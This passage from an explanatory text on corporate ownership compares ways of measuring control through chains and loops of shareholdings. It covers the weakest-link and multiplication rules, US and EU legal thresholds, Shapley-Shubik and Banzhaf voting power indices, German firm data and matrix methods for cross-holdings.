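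When Edwards and Weichenrieder measured control by the votes of the largest direct shareholder, both effects appeared. Ten more percentage points of votes, with cash-flow rights unchanged, were associated with a ratio about 15 per cent lower, and ten more points of cash-flow rights with a ratio about 16 per cent higher. Both effects disappeared when they traced control to the ultimate owner and used the weakest link. The difference came from firms with a pyramid, for which the estimates switched sign and were no longer statistically significant. The estimates for firms without one barely changed. Edwards and Weichenrieder knew of no reason why control through a pyramid should affect share prices differently, so they concluded that the weakest-link rule measured that control badly.

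This is fair evidence against the rule, but not strong enough to dismiss it. The direct shareholder's votes and cash-flow rights were usually equal, so relatively few firms can be used to separate their effects. Also, Claessens and colleagues used the weakest link to measure control in 1,301 firms in eight East Asian economies. They found, as expected, that firm value rose with the largest shareholder's cash-flow rights and fell where control exceeded them. Their figures probably understate control, because the data covered only listed companies. At the end of 1996, the three biggest Korean groups had 149 affiliated firms, of which only 41 were listed.

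In the German results, measures that stopped at the direct shareholder explained share prices at least as well as measures that went up to the ultimate owner. This casts doubt on the value of tracing chains at all. But a share price reflects how well investors expect whoever runs the company to treat them, so it can be the same whether or not the person at the top of the chain controls the company at the bottom.

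### What the laws count

Legislators and regulators have had to choose rules too, without waiting for a theory of control. A company needs to know whether it may buy a television station or take a customer's money, and an official must be able to check the answer.

American broadcasting law uses multiplication with an exception for majorities. The Federal Communications Commission, or FCC, limits how many stations one party may own, so it has to decide when an indirect stake counts. Its formula multiplies the stakes down the chain but leaves out any link above 50 per cent. In the rule's example, A owns 10 per cent of company X, X owns 60 per cent of company Y, and Y owns 25 per cent of a licensed station. X counts as holding 25 per cent of the station, because its majority stake in Y is left out of the calculation. A counts as holding 2.5 per cent, below the usual benchmark of 5 per cent,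 so A's stake does not count towards the limits. The eCFR, the US government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, still had the same formula in August 2026 in a related rule for a wireless broadband service.

This hybrid handles the 90 and 25 per cent chain better than any of the three pure rules. It gives that owner 25 per cent, the share of votes the owner can direct, and gives the owner with 26 and 25 per cent only 6.5 per cent. In its 1995 Federal Register notice, the commission described the aim as identifying interests that could influence a station's core operations, such as programming. The thresholds are low because someone can have that influence without being able to win a vote. Where the commission wants to catch a large financial stake, it multiplies the majority links too. Under a cable ownership rule published by govinfo, for example, X would have 15 per cent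 in the same chain.

US sanctions law applies a form of majority rule at each link in a chain of ownership. The United States "blocks" certain people by freezing their property and banning Americans from dealing with them. OFAC (2014), the Treasury office that runs the programme, explained that a company is also blocked if blocked persons own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly. Indirect ownership means ownership through companies that themselves meet the 50 per cent test. If a blocked person owns half of firm A and firm A owns half of firm B, firm B is blocked, even though the person is entitled to only a quarter of its profits. Unlike the majority rule as defined here, the test counts a stake of exactly half.

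Even specialists sometimes multiply stakes by mistake. JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, a legal commentary, correctly treats every company in a chain of 70 and 80 per cent stakes as blocked. But it then multiplies two 60 per cent stakes and reports "effective" ownership of 36 per cent. That figure would seem to leave the second company unblocked, although under OFAC's guidance it is blocked too.

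The cascade gives strange results if we read it as a measure of influence. A company at the bottom of three links of exactly 50 per cent is blocked, although the blocked person at the top has only 12.5 per cent of its profits, while a company that the same person directly owns 49 per cent of is not blocked unless other blocked persons hold at least another 1 per cent. The rule makes more sense as an instruction to banks, which have to decide quickly whether to stop a payment. A fixed threshold lets them do so without judging who really runs the customer. The rule also prevents a blocked person from escaping it by adding majority-owned companies to the chain.

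The Commerce Department copied this approach for export controls in September 2025. Its affiliates rule extends the restrictions on certain listed foreign companies to any firm in which they own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. The rule is meant to stop listed companies from buying American technology through subsidiaries with different names. As part of a trade truce with China, the department suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Unless the department has extended the suspension, the rule applies again.

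The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation combines multiplication with a test for control. It calculates indirect stakes by multiplying down the chain, then applies its 25 per cent threshold for beneficial owners to the result. Under that test alone, somebody with control at every level could stay off the register by adding a company, since three links of 60 per cent make only 21.6 per cent. The regulation therefore also covers control, which through shares means 50 per cent plus one share or vote at each level. If a chain mixes control with smaller stakes, the regulation covers people who control a company with a direct stake of 25 per cent or more in the company at the end of the chain, and people who own 25 per cent or more of a company that controls it.

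The person passes every law's test in the 60 and 55 per cent chain, but the laws give different results once a third link is added. Suppose firm B owns 30 per cent of firm C, and the person at the top is on the relevant American list where a law requires it.

| Law | Working | Result for firm C |
|---|---|---|
| US broadcasting | 60% and 55% drop out, leaving 30% | Stake counts towards ownership limits |
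| US sanctions | Firms A and B are blocked, but B has only 30% of C | Not blocked |
| US affiliates rule, when in force | Same calculation as for sanctions | Not restricted, though the stake is a warning sign for exporters |
| EU anti-money-laundering | The product is 9.9%, but the person controls B, which holds over 25% | Person is a beneficial owner |

The two laws that count the person are meant to find possible influence or a hidden person. Including too many people does less harm under these laws, because being listed usually means disclosure or a limit on buying more stations. A blocked company can lose its bank accounts, so the sanctions rule leaves out a firm in which other shareholders hold 70 per cent. The pattern can reverse when stakes are exactly half. With three links of 50 per cent, the sanctions rule covers the bottom company, but under the EU regulation the person has a stake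 of 12.5 per cent and no control through shares.

Another American rule calculates equity and votes separately, much as the map of owners does. Federal law restricts foreign ownership of broadcasters and telephone companies. The FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020) multiplies equity through every link, including those that carry control. For votes, it treats a link of 50 per cent or more as 100 per cent. A foreign owner at the top of the 60, 55 and 30 per cent chain would therefore have 9.9 per cent of the equity in firm C and 30 per cent of the votes.

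The commission goes further with partnerships. Its update in the Federal Register (2026), in force since May, concerns investors who put money into a partnership but do not manage it. Suppose such an investor supplies 5 per cent of the capital of a partnership that holds 40 per cent of the votes in a company. If the partnership agreement keeps the investor out of the business, the commission counts the investor as having 2 per cent of the votes, in proportion to the investor's equity. Otherwise, it "deems" the investor to have the partnership's full 40 per cent.

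The commission says it uses these deemed votes to measure foreign influence, separately from whether the investor has any actual power to decide. Even a deemed interest of 100 per cent does not mean the commission has found control. An investor with a deemed interest of 50 per cent or more but no actual control may ask for advance approval to increase the holding, though only up to 49.99 per cent. Ten investors in the same partnership could each be deemed to have 40 per cent of the votes, so the figures can't be meaningfully added together. This isn't a problem when the commission only needs to know which foreign investors to examine.

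## Measuring control by the chance of deciding a vote

None of the three rules for combining stakes accounts for who holds the rest of the shares. A voting power index does, because it measures how often a voter's choice decides the outcome, given everyone else's votes. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) counts such indices as one of six families of methods for measuring power in networks.

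A voter's power by this measure can be very different from its share of the votes. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (De Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers in 1958. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, or 6 per cent of the total. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg had no power by this measure, because its vote would have mattered only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, and those countries all had even numbers of votes.

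### Two ways to count

*How Weak Is the Weakest-Link Principle?* (Edwards and Weichenrieder, 2004) gives the example of a company whose three shareholders have 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the votes. A proposal needs at least half the votes to pass, so any two shareholders can pass it together, but none can pass it alone.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed their index in 1954. To calculate it, we list every order in which the shareholders could join in support of a proposal. In each order, one shareholder is pivotal, meaning that their votes turn a losing group into a winning one. A shareholder's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of orders in which they are pivotal. If a proposal needs the support of any two of three shareholders, the second to join is always pivotal. Each shareholder comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third.

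The other common method is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965, although the geneticist Lionel Penrose had the idea in 1946. We list every combination of yes and no votes the other shareholders could cast, and count those in which this shareholder's vote would change the result. For the 45 per cent holder, this happens in two of the four combinations, those where the other two shareholders disagree. Her chance of deciding the vote, called her Banzhaf measure, is therefore one half. The other two shareholders also score one half. Many researchers rescale the scores to add up to 100 per cent. The rescaled score is called the Banzhaf index, and here it is one third for each shareholder.

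The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices often disagree. If the stakes are 50, 39.9 and 10.1 per cent and a proposal needs more than half the votes, the largest holder cannot win alone, but nothing passes without it. The Shapley-Shubik indices are 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7 per cent, and the Banzhaf indices are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. Both give the 39.9 per cent holder no more power than the 10.1 per cent holder, because each can only give the largest holder the extra votes it needs.

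Rescaling the Banzhaf measure loses information. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2003) compare three equal voters under two rules. Each voter has a one-in-four chance of being decisive if decisions must be unanimous, and a one-in-two chance under simple majority. The rescaled index is a third in both cases, so it does not show that each voter has twice as much power under simple majority.

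We also cannot add the unscaled chances together. In the 1958 Council, France and West Germany each had a 31.25 per cent chance of being decisive and Belgium had 18.75 per cent, which adds up to 81.25 per cent. If the three had agreed to always vote together, their joint chance would have been 75 per cent. The calculation therefore needs to treat shareholders who have signed a voting agreement as a single holder.

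Felsenthal and Machover also argue that the two methods measure different things. Shapley and Shubik took their index from a theory of games in which the winners divide a fixed prize, and it estimates each player's share. The Banzhaf measure estimates a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. A vote on selling a factory affects every shareholder, including those who voted against the outcome, so the Banzhaf measure seems better suited to a study of human influence. It also comes close to the test of whether a human could have changed the result.

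### One large holder and many small ones

Edwards and Weichenrieder apply both indices to a company with one 40 per cent holder and sixty holders of 1 per cent. For the Shapley-Shubik index, the large holder is equally likely to come at any of 61 places in the order. It is pivotal if between 11 and 50 small holders have joined before it, as is the case in 40 of the 61 places, or 65.57 per cent (they print 65.61). Each small holder has an index of 0.57 per cent.

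The large holder's Banzhaf index is almost exactly 100 per cent. The calculation gives every combination of votes the same weight, as if each small holder tossed a coin. Sixty coins nearly always produce between 20 and 40 heads. The large holder's vote decides the outcome whenever 11 to 50 small holders are in favour, which is the case in all but about one in ten million votes.

The gap between 66 and 100 per cent comes from what each index assumes about the small holders. When shareholders vote by independent coin tosses, the small holders' votes mostly cancel out. De Raaij and colleagues cite a 1977 result by Philip Straffin that also describes the Shapley-Shubik index in terms of random voting. For each proposal, a probability between 0 and 1 is drawn at random, and every shareholder votes yes with that same probability. Any number of small holders from 0 to 60 is then equally likely to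 vote yes. Landslides are common, and in about a third of cases the small holders decide the outcome without the large one.

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) objects that Straffin's version treats voters like "identical clones", so the result no longer depends on the voting rules alone. That is true, but treating votes as independent coin tosses is also an assumption. Penrose defended it on the grounds that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, which makes voting more random than it looks to the voter. This defence is harder to apply to shareholders who have all just read the same bad company results.

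A simple formula covers the case of countless small holders, which the literature calls an "ocean". Suppose the large holder has a fraction *x* of the votes, less than half, and joins after a fraction *t* of the ocean, where every *t* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The ocean has by then contributed (1 − *x*)*t* of all votes. The large holder is pivotal if that is not yet a majority but becomes one when we add *x*:

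½ − x < (1 − x)t ≤ ½

The range for (1 − *x*)*t* has width *x*, so the range for *t* has width *x*/(1 − *x*), which is the large holder's Shapley-Shubik index. A 5 per cent stake gives an index of 5.3 per cent, a 25 per cent stake gives 33.3 per cent, and a 45 per cent stake gives 81.8 per cent. The index rises smoothly through the 20 per cent threshold common in studies of ownership, from 23.5 per cent for a 19 per cent stake to 26.6 per cent for a 21 per cent stake.

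The large holder's Banzhaf index is 100 per cent for any stake *x*, even one of 5 per cent. The index assumes that each holder is equally likely to vote for or against, so countless small holders split exactly in half and any block of votes decides the outcome. Edwards and Weichenrieder regard this as a reason not to use the Banzhaf index for shareholders. Researchers rarely know who holds the small stakes, and the index is very sensitive to what they assume. If the other 95 per cent belongs to 190 holders with half a per cent each, the 5 per cent holder's Banzhaf index falls from 100 to 5.91 per cent, while the Shapley-Shubik index falls only from 5.26 to 5.24 per cent.

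However, much of that fall comes from rescaling. With 190 small holders, the 5 per cent holder still has about a 53 per cent chance of deciding the vote. The index is so low because it divides that chance by the sum of all the holders' chances, which is large because each of the 190 small holders has a chance of about 4 per cent. The unscaled chance is much less erratic and approaches 100 per cent as the number of small holders grows.

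Some evidence also favours the Banzhaf index. Felsenthal and Machover mention a study by Dennis Leech of large corporations with a few very large shareholders and many small ones. The Banzhaf index matched expert judgement of the large shareholders' real power much better than the Shapley-Shubik index did. De Raaij and colleagues call the empirical question contentious.

### When a voter is itself a company

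In 1963 Shapley asked how far one may treat firms, committees and unions "as though they were individual players". Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio take up his question in *The Algebraic Structures of Social Organizations* (2025). The question applies to every ownership chain because firm A casts its votes in firm B as one block, even though firm A's own shareholders may have voted on who decides how to cast them.

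Suppose Ann is one of three equal owners of firm A, which is one of three equal owners of firm B. The other two owners of firm B are individuals. For simplicity, firm A's owners vote directly on how it should vote at firm B, and everyone except Ann votes by tossing a coin. Ann decides firm A's vote when its other two owners disagree, which has a chance of one half. Firm A's vote decides the result at firm B when the two individuals disagree, which also has a chance of one half. The coin tosses are independent, so Ann's chance of deciding what firm B does is ½ × ½, or 25 per cent. Listing all 16 combinations of the other four people's votes gives the same answer, since Ann is decisive in four of them.

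*Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) proves a general theorem of this kind for votes made up of other votes. The theorem makes a voter's power much easier to calculate. In Slovenia, for example, local and professional bodies elect the members of the National Council. Calculating one voter's power over the council directly would require going through every combination of votes by about two million people. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Greenwald and Goktas, 2024) instead multiplies the voter's power at each level, and finds that a voter in the town of Velenje has about three times the power of one in the capital, Ljubljana.

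Shapley-Shubik indices cannot generally be multiplied along a chain of ownership. Ann has an index of one third in firm A, and firm A has one third in firm B, so the product is 11.1 per cent. But Ann is pivotal in 16 of the 120 orders in which the five people could join, or 13.3 per cent. Straffin's version explains the gap, because it assumes that everyone shares the same leaning. When opinion is evenly divided in firm A, it is evenly divided in firm B as well, so close votes tend to happen at both levels together. This gives Ann a better chance of deciding both votes than the product suggests.

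No other reasonable index would solve this problem. *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* (2005) proves that only the Banzhaf index satisfies the product rule and two modest conditions. The first is that no voter has negative power and at least one has positive power. The second is that when a rule change lets more groups win, the change in each voter's power depends only on which groups those are.

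This result gives the multiplication rule a theoretical basis, but only if we multiply the chances of deciding each vote down the chain, rather than the stakes. The holder of a stake above 50 per cent is certain to decide an ordinary vote, so that stake leaves the product unchanged, as it does under the majority rule and American broadcasting law. A smaller stake can give its holder anything from no control to nearly full control, depending on the other shareholders.

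The theorem supports multiplying Banzhaf indices but not Shapley-Shubik indices, which creates a dilemma in practice. If a very large number of small holders own the remaining shares in every company, multiplying the Banzhaf indices gives 100 per cent for all four chains that score 25 per cent under the weakest-link rule. Multiplying the Shapley-Shubik indices puts the chains in a sensible order, with 1.2 per cent for four links of 25 per cent, 11.7 per cent for the chain of 26 and 25 per cent, and 33.3 per cent for both the chain of 90 and 25 per cent and the direct stake of 25 per cent.

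Edwards and Weichenrieder multiplied Shapley-Shubik indices anyway, because the true index for a whole pyramid was hard to calculate. They acknowledged that the product is not the true index. Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio have since published explicit formulas for both indices in such compound votes.

### Where the product rule breaks down

The rule requires each vote to be balanced, meaning that whenever one group of shareholders lacks the votes to win, all the other shareholders together have enough. A simple majority of an odd number of equal votes is balanced, but a two-thirds majority is not. *The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games* (Haimanko, 2017) includes this condition in its account of Owen's work. Randolph and colleagues later presented the condition as previously undocumented.

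Suppose the other two owners of firm B are now companies, and each votes yes only if both of its own shareholders agree. If those shareholders vote by coin toss, each company votes yes a quarter of the time. The chance that the two companies disagree is 37.5 per cent, so Ann's chance of deciding what firm B does falls from 25 to 18.75 per cent, even though her own chain of ownership is unchanged. Randolph and colleagues fix this with an extended version of the measure, which can still be calculated level by level, though more slowly.

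The Banzhaf index can mislead even for a single vote if the required majority is high, because it treats votes as coin tosses, which almost never produce a three-quarters majority. De Raaij and colleagues noticed this when one of them calculated voting weights for Ontario County in New York, where the law requires each town's voting power to match its population. For decisions needing three quarters of the votes, the best match gave the town of Victor 26.5 per cent of the votes for 14.1 per cent of the population. With more than 25 per cent, Victor could block such decisions alone, yet the index rated it no more powerful than its population justified. The index could also understate the power of a shareholder with just over a quarter of a German company, who can usually block a merger. De Raaij and colleagues propose assuming that each voter says yes with a probability equal to the required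 majority, which makes close votes likely again.

Shareholders can also abstain. *Multilinear extensions and values for multichoice games* (2010) shows that the Banzhaf value of a compound vote is no longer the product of its parts' values once voters have more than two options.

Correlated votes are probably the most serious problem in applying this measure to ownership chains. If the other two owners of firm A always vote the same way, Ann's chance of deciding the firm's vote is zero, although her Banzhaf measure is still one half. She would decide every vote if the other two always opposed each other.

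Multiplying the chances at each level can give the wrong answer when votes at different levels are correlated. Suppose two asset managers each own a third of firm A and a third of firm B. Ann owns the rest of firm A, and firm A owns the rest of firm B. Each manager votes the same way at both meetings, and the two agree on nine proposals out of ten. Ann decides firm A's vote, and firm A decides firm B's, exactly when the managers disagree, so Ann has a 10 per cent chance of deciding firm B's vote. Multiplying the 10 per cent chances at the two levels gives only 1 per cent. The standard Banzhaf calculation, which assumes coin tosses at each level, gives 25 per cent.

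*The Product Paradox of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 1998) shows that when two committees share some members and a resolution needs the approval of both, one voter can have more power than another in each committee but less power over the joint decision. A researcher who finds the same large investor at several levels of a chain should therefore not multiply that investor's chances of deciding the vote at each level. The researcher should instead list the possible combinations of votes across the whole structure, with the investor appearing once, and if possible use past voting records instead of assuming that yes and no votes are equally likely.

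### Linotype-Hell

Estimates of who controlled Linotype-Hell, a German firm whose largest shareholders were Siemens and Frega, depend heavily on the choice of measure. Siemens had a third of the votes and Frega a sixth. If decisions need a simple majority and the other half of the votes is treated as an ocean of small holders, the Shapley-Shubik index is 44.4 per cent for Siemens and 11.1 per cent for Frega. The Siemens family had the only large stake in Siemens, 10 per cent, so its index there is 0.10/0.90, or 11.1 per cent. In Frega, Commerzbank had 40 per cent and needed only one of the three 20 per cent holders to win a vote, so its index is 50 per cent and theirs are 16.7 per cent each. Multiplying the indices along each chain gives the Siemens family 44.4 per cent of 11.1 per cent, or 4.9 per cent, in Linotype-Hell.

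Edwards and Weichenrieder use a shortcut for the Banzhaf index. Half of the ocean votes yes, so we can remove the ocean and subtract half of its votes from the number needed to win. In Linotype-Hell, this lowers the number needed from 50 to 25 per cent of all votes. Siemens reaches 25 per cent alone, and Frega's votes never matter. In Siemens, the number needed falls from 50 to 5 per cent, which the family reaches alone.

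| Owner | Stakes multiplied | Weakest link | Shapley-Shubik multiplied | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens family | 3.3% | 10% | 4.9% | 100% |
| Commerzbank | 6.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 0 |
| Each other owner of Frega | 3.3% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 0 |

Under the weakest-link rule, Frega's three smaller owners rank equal with Commerzbank and above the Siemens family, which is hard to defend. Edwards and Weichenrieder find the Shapley-Shubik figures plausible. In them, the family and Commerzbank are close together and well ahead of the three smaller owners.

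They reject the Banzhaf result as implausible, and the idea that a family with 10 per cent of Siemens had complete control of Linotype-Hell does seem far-fetched. Siemens's own control of Linotype-Hell is more believable. If none of Linotype-Hell's small shareholders had voted, Siemens would have cast two thirds of the votes, enough to win every ordinary vote. The weak point is the assumption that the holders of the other 90 per cent of Siemens would split so evenly that the family always decided. A researcher could keep the Banzhaf approach and replace that assumption with data on who actually votes, but would need attendance records for each meeting.

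### Six measures for 207 German firms

Edwards and Weichenrieder tested the measures on their 621 records, which cover 207 non-financial firms from 1991 to 1993. They measured the largest owner's control in six ways. Three consider only the direct shareholder, using its share of the votes, its Shapley-Shubik index when decisions need a 50 per cent majority, or its index when they need 75 per cent. They included 75 per cent because German mergers usually need that majority. The other three trace control up to the ultimate owner, using the weakest link in the chain, the product of the Shapley-Shubik indices with a 50 per cent majority, or the product with a 75 per cent majority.

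They then tested how well each measure explained a firm's market-to-book ratio, allowing for its size, debts, growth and some accounting differences. The last two columns of the table show the estimated effect on the logarithm of that ratio when control or cash-flow rights rise from 0 to 100 per cent. An effect of −0.27 for control, for example, means that ten more percentage points of control are associated with a ratio about 2.7 per cent lower.

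| Measure of the largest owner's control | Mean | Median | Effect of control | Effect of cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: share of votes | 57.6% | 53.0% | −1.57 | +1.50 |
| Direct: index, 50% majority | 78.3% | 100% | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| Direct: index, 75% majority | 62.4% | 50.8% | −0.69 | +0.79 |
| Ultimate: weakest link | 51.4% | 51.0% | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Ultimate: indices multiplied, 50% majority | 69.1% | 100% | −0.27 | +0.36 |
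| Ultimate: indices multiplied, 75% majority | 51.9% | 50.0% | +0.64 or −0.70 | −0.32 or +0.59 |

In the last row, the first figure is for firms where employees fill a third of the supervisory board, and the second is for firms where they fill half.

In the German data, the gap between control and cash-flow rights depends on how control is measured. The largest direct shareholder was entitled to 55 per cent of the profits on average. The gap was only 2 percentage points if control is measured by the share of votes, but 23 points if it is measured by the index with a 50 per cent majority. By that index, the largest shareholder had complete control in about two thirds of the records. Control and cash-flow rights can therefore differ a great deal without a pyramid or special shares.

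All three direct measures show the expected effects, negative for control and positive for cash-flow rights, although the statistical evidence is weaker for the direct index with a 50 per cent majority. Both effects disappear with the weakest link. They return when the indices with a 50 per cent majority are multiplied, and each is significant at the 5 per cent level. This is the study's most direct evidence on how to measure control through a chain, and it favours multiplying voting power over taking the weakest link.

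This evidence is not strong, though. The effects for firms with a pyramid were smaller and, taken alone, not statistically significant, although they did not differ significantly from those for firms without one. With a 75 per cent majority, multiplying the indices gave results that Edwards and Weichenrieder could not explain, including the wrong sign for cash-flow rights in firms with fewer employee representatives. They judged that measure unsatisfactory too.

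The measures also explained share prices about equally well. Combined with the other variables, each accounted for between 46 and 48 per cent of the changes in a firm's ratio over time. The weakest-link measure explained slightly less than the others.

Edwards and Weichenrieder also tried a simpler model in which only the gap between control and cash-flow rights matters. It fitted five of the six measures, although for direct votes and the weakest link it gave sensible results only in firms without a pyramid. Closing the average gap would raise the market-to-book ratio by 4.9 to 7.6 per cent, and the five estimates did not differ significantly. The second-largest owner's control had no detectable effect.

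### What the German results can support

Edwards and Weichenrieder suggest two reasons why tracing control to the ultimate owner did not improve the results. Their methods of tracing control may all be inadequate, or pyramids may serve other purposes, such as sharing a joint venture or moving money between firms when outside finance is hard to get. Their sample underrepresents pyramids, so it can't show which explanation is right.

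The estimates also rest on small changes. The method compares each firm with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between firms. But a firm's largest direct stake typically varied by only about 5 percentage points over the three years, compared with about 27 points between firms. Causation could also run the other way, for example if an owner with inside knowledge buys more shares when they are cheap. Edwards and Weichenrieder checked for this and found no sign of it, though they warn that some of their variables were weak. In their 2004 paper on 97 large firms, they had concluded that neither direct nor traced measures were adequate on their own.

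Even a perfect result would cover only one kind of influence, because share prices mainly reflect how investors expect to be treated. The regressions don't show whether the largest owner got the products, jobs or safety standards he or she wanted, and they provide no information about people with small stakes, such as the teacher with her pension.

Felsenthal and Machover emphasise that the indices measure only the power that voting rules give a person before anything is known about the voters. Actual power also depends on persuasion, bargaining and how much each voter cares about the matter. In the company with a 40 per cent holder, the Banzhaf method gives each 1 per cent holder about a one in fifteen million chance of deciding a vote. But a 1 per cent holder who persuades 49 of the others to oppose a proposal will defeat it, however the large holder votes.

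## Adding up several paths and loops without counting twice

A rule for a single chain is not enough when someone holds a stake in the same company through several routes, or when companies own shares in each other, directly or in a circle (a cross-holding). A researcher then has to combine routes and owners without double counting. In a cross-holding, the researcher may count the same stake again on each trip round the loop. Even without a loop, a researcher can double count by crediting a person with influence over a company, then crediting the same influence to the fund or holding company in between.

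Checking that the figures for a company's ultimate owners add up to 100 per cent catches both errors, because each dollar of profit ends up with one recipient and nobody can cast the same vote twice.

### Four owners with 165 per cent

The weakest-link rule can fail this check even when there is no loop and the total includes only people. In an example from Edwards and Weichenrieder, firms K and L each have half the votes in firm J. Two people own 25 and 75 per cent of K, and two others own 60 and 40 per cent of L.

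| Owner's stake | Share of J's profits | Weakest link | Votes in J the owner can direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of K | 12.5% | 25% | 0 |
| 75% of K | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of L | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of L | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 165% | 100% |

K has only 50 per cent of the votes in J, but the weakest-link rule credits its two owners with 75 per cent between them. The last column instead gives K's whole block to the majority owner, who can always outvote the other.

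Researchers who use the weakest-link rule have mostly avoided the problem by not adding up paths. La Porta and colleagues gave control to the owner with the largest stake. Claessens and colleagues divided it equally among all owners above a threshold. In their example, a family has 30 per cent of the votes and a widely held corporation has 10 per cent. With a 10 per cent threshold each gets half the control, and with a 20 per cent threshold the family gets all of it. Edwards and Weichenrieder object that the corporation, with a third of the family's votes, should get less than half the control but more than none. Such cases are common. In a study Edwards and Weichenrieder cite of firms with a controlling owner, 45 per cent of the European firms and 32 per cent of the Asian ones had another owner with at least 10 per cent of the votes.

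### A company that partly owns itself

Claessens and colleagues also give an example with a loop. A shareholder has 25 per cent of the votes in firm A, firm A owns all of firm B, and firm B owns 50 per cent of firm A. They credit the shareholder with 50 per cent of the control of firm A, which counts the same 25 per cent stake twice, once as a direct holding and once through the chain from firm A to firm B and back.

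Edwards and Weichenrieder argue that 50 per cent greatly overstates the shareholder's control. Firm B's managers cast half the votes in firm A, so they can never lose a majority vote there and will usually win. If they disagree with the shareholder, a 25 per cent stake will seldom help the shareholder prevail.

As a share of the profits, though, 50 per cent is correct. *Beyond cash flow and voting rights* (Almeida, Park and colleagues, 2008) calculates such shares by following one dollar of dividends. When firm A pays out a dollar, the shareholder gets 25 cents, firm B gets 50 cents and other investors get 25 cents. Firm B passes its 50 cents to firm A, which pays it out again, and this time the shareholder gets 12.5 cents. The payments of 25, 12.5, 6.25 cents and so on add up to 0.25/(1 − 0.5), or 50 cents. This matches the control figure only by coincidence. If firm B owned 40 per cent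 of firm A, the shareholder would get 0.25/0.6, or 41.7 per cent of the profits, while the method of Claessens and colleagues would still give 50 per cent.

Control of firm A depends on who runs it now, which the percentages don't show. Firm A owns firm B, so whoever runs firm A can appoint firm B's managers and, through them, cast half the votes at firm A's meetings. A shareholder with 25 per cent of firm A who already runs it therefore commands 75 per cent of the votes and is almost impossible to remove. If someone else runs firm A, the same shareholder faces a block of 50 per cent. If the law or firm A's articles stop firm B from voting its parent's shares, the shareholder casts 25 of the remaining 50 votes. For a loop, a map of owners should therefore record who holds the board seats and whether each company may vote the shares it owns in its parent.

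### Solving a loop exactly

Following a dollar by hand is practical for one loop, but a large business group may have dozens. Brioschi, Buzzacchi and Colombo published a general method in 1989, which is easiest to see with two firms. Suppose firms A and B have no debts and each has assets worth 100, not counting their shares in each other. Firm A owns half of firm B, and firm B owns 40 per cent of firm A. Ana owns the other 60 per cent of firm A, and Ben owns the other half of firm B. The value of each firm depends on the value of the other:

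V(A) = 100 + 0.5 × V(B)

V(B) = 100 + 0.4 × V(A)

Putting the second equation into the first gives V(A) = 150/0.8 = 187.5, and so V(B) = 175. Both values are right, since someone who bought all of firm A would get its assets and half of firm B. But they add up to 362.5, and the two firms have only 200 of assets between them. Ana's 60 per cent of firm A is worth 112.5 and Ben's half of firm B is worth 87.5, which add up to 200.

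The same reasoning gives each person's share of each firm's profits. A dollar that goes once round the loop shrinks to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 cents, so we multiply the stakes along the direct route and divide by 1 − 0.2 to include every trip round the loop. Ana gets 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent, of what firm A earns from its own assets, and 0.6 × 0.5/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, of what firm B earns from its own assets. Ben gets the remaining 25 per cent from A and 62.5 per cent from B.

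For larger groups, we put the firms' stakes in each other into a table of numbers, or matrix, called W. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of firm *j* that firm *i* owns. Multiplying W by itself gives the combined stakes over all routes of two links, multiplying again gives the routes of three links, and so on. If the row *f* lists a person's direct stakes in each firm, the person's total shares of the profits are

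u = f × (I + W + W² + W³ + …) = f × (I − W)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For firms A and B, the top row of (I − W)⁻¹ is 1.25 and 0.625, and the bottom row is 0.5 and 1.25. Ana owns 60 per cent of firm A and none of firm B directly, so her shares are 60 per cent of the top row, which gives 75 and 37.5 per cent again.

Leaving out the I at the start of the sum gives the integrated ownership matrix, which lists the stakes the firms hold in each other and in themselves over all routes. Firm A has an integrated stake of 25 per cent in itself. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) uses a similar loop to explain that a person's integrated stake in a company can exceed her direct one because she owns part of the company, which owns part of itself.

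The method fails if a group of firms belongs entirely to its own members, because the profits then never reach anyone outside. Glattfelder and Battiston (2009) write in *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* that this never happens in ownership networks, but it can happen in a data set. Like many researchers, they scaled the recorded stakes in each company up to 100 per cent, because the missing ones are nearly always very small. If the only recorded owner of each of two firms is the other firm, scaling up makes each the sole owner of the other, and the formula divides by zero. Recording the missing shareholders as a separate owner avoids this.

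The matrix also shows how far an owner is from each firm. Almeida and colleagues define a firm's position as the average number of links between it and the owner, weighted by how much of the profit arrives over each route. Ana receives 60 cents of each dollar of firm A's profit over one link, 12 cents over three links, and smaller amounts over longer routes, so the average is 1.5 links. For firm B it is 2.5. The average is worth recording next to her share because her intentions can get lost at each extra layer.

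### Add up the people and list the intermediaries separately

Ana and Ben together account for 100 per cent of each firm's profits. If we also add the integrated stakes that the firms have in each other and in themselves, the total rises to 175 per cent for firm A and 187.5 per cent for firm B. Researchers should therefore add up only the ultimate owners' stakes, and keep separate the share that passes through an intermediary, which is useful for showing how much depends on that intermediary.

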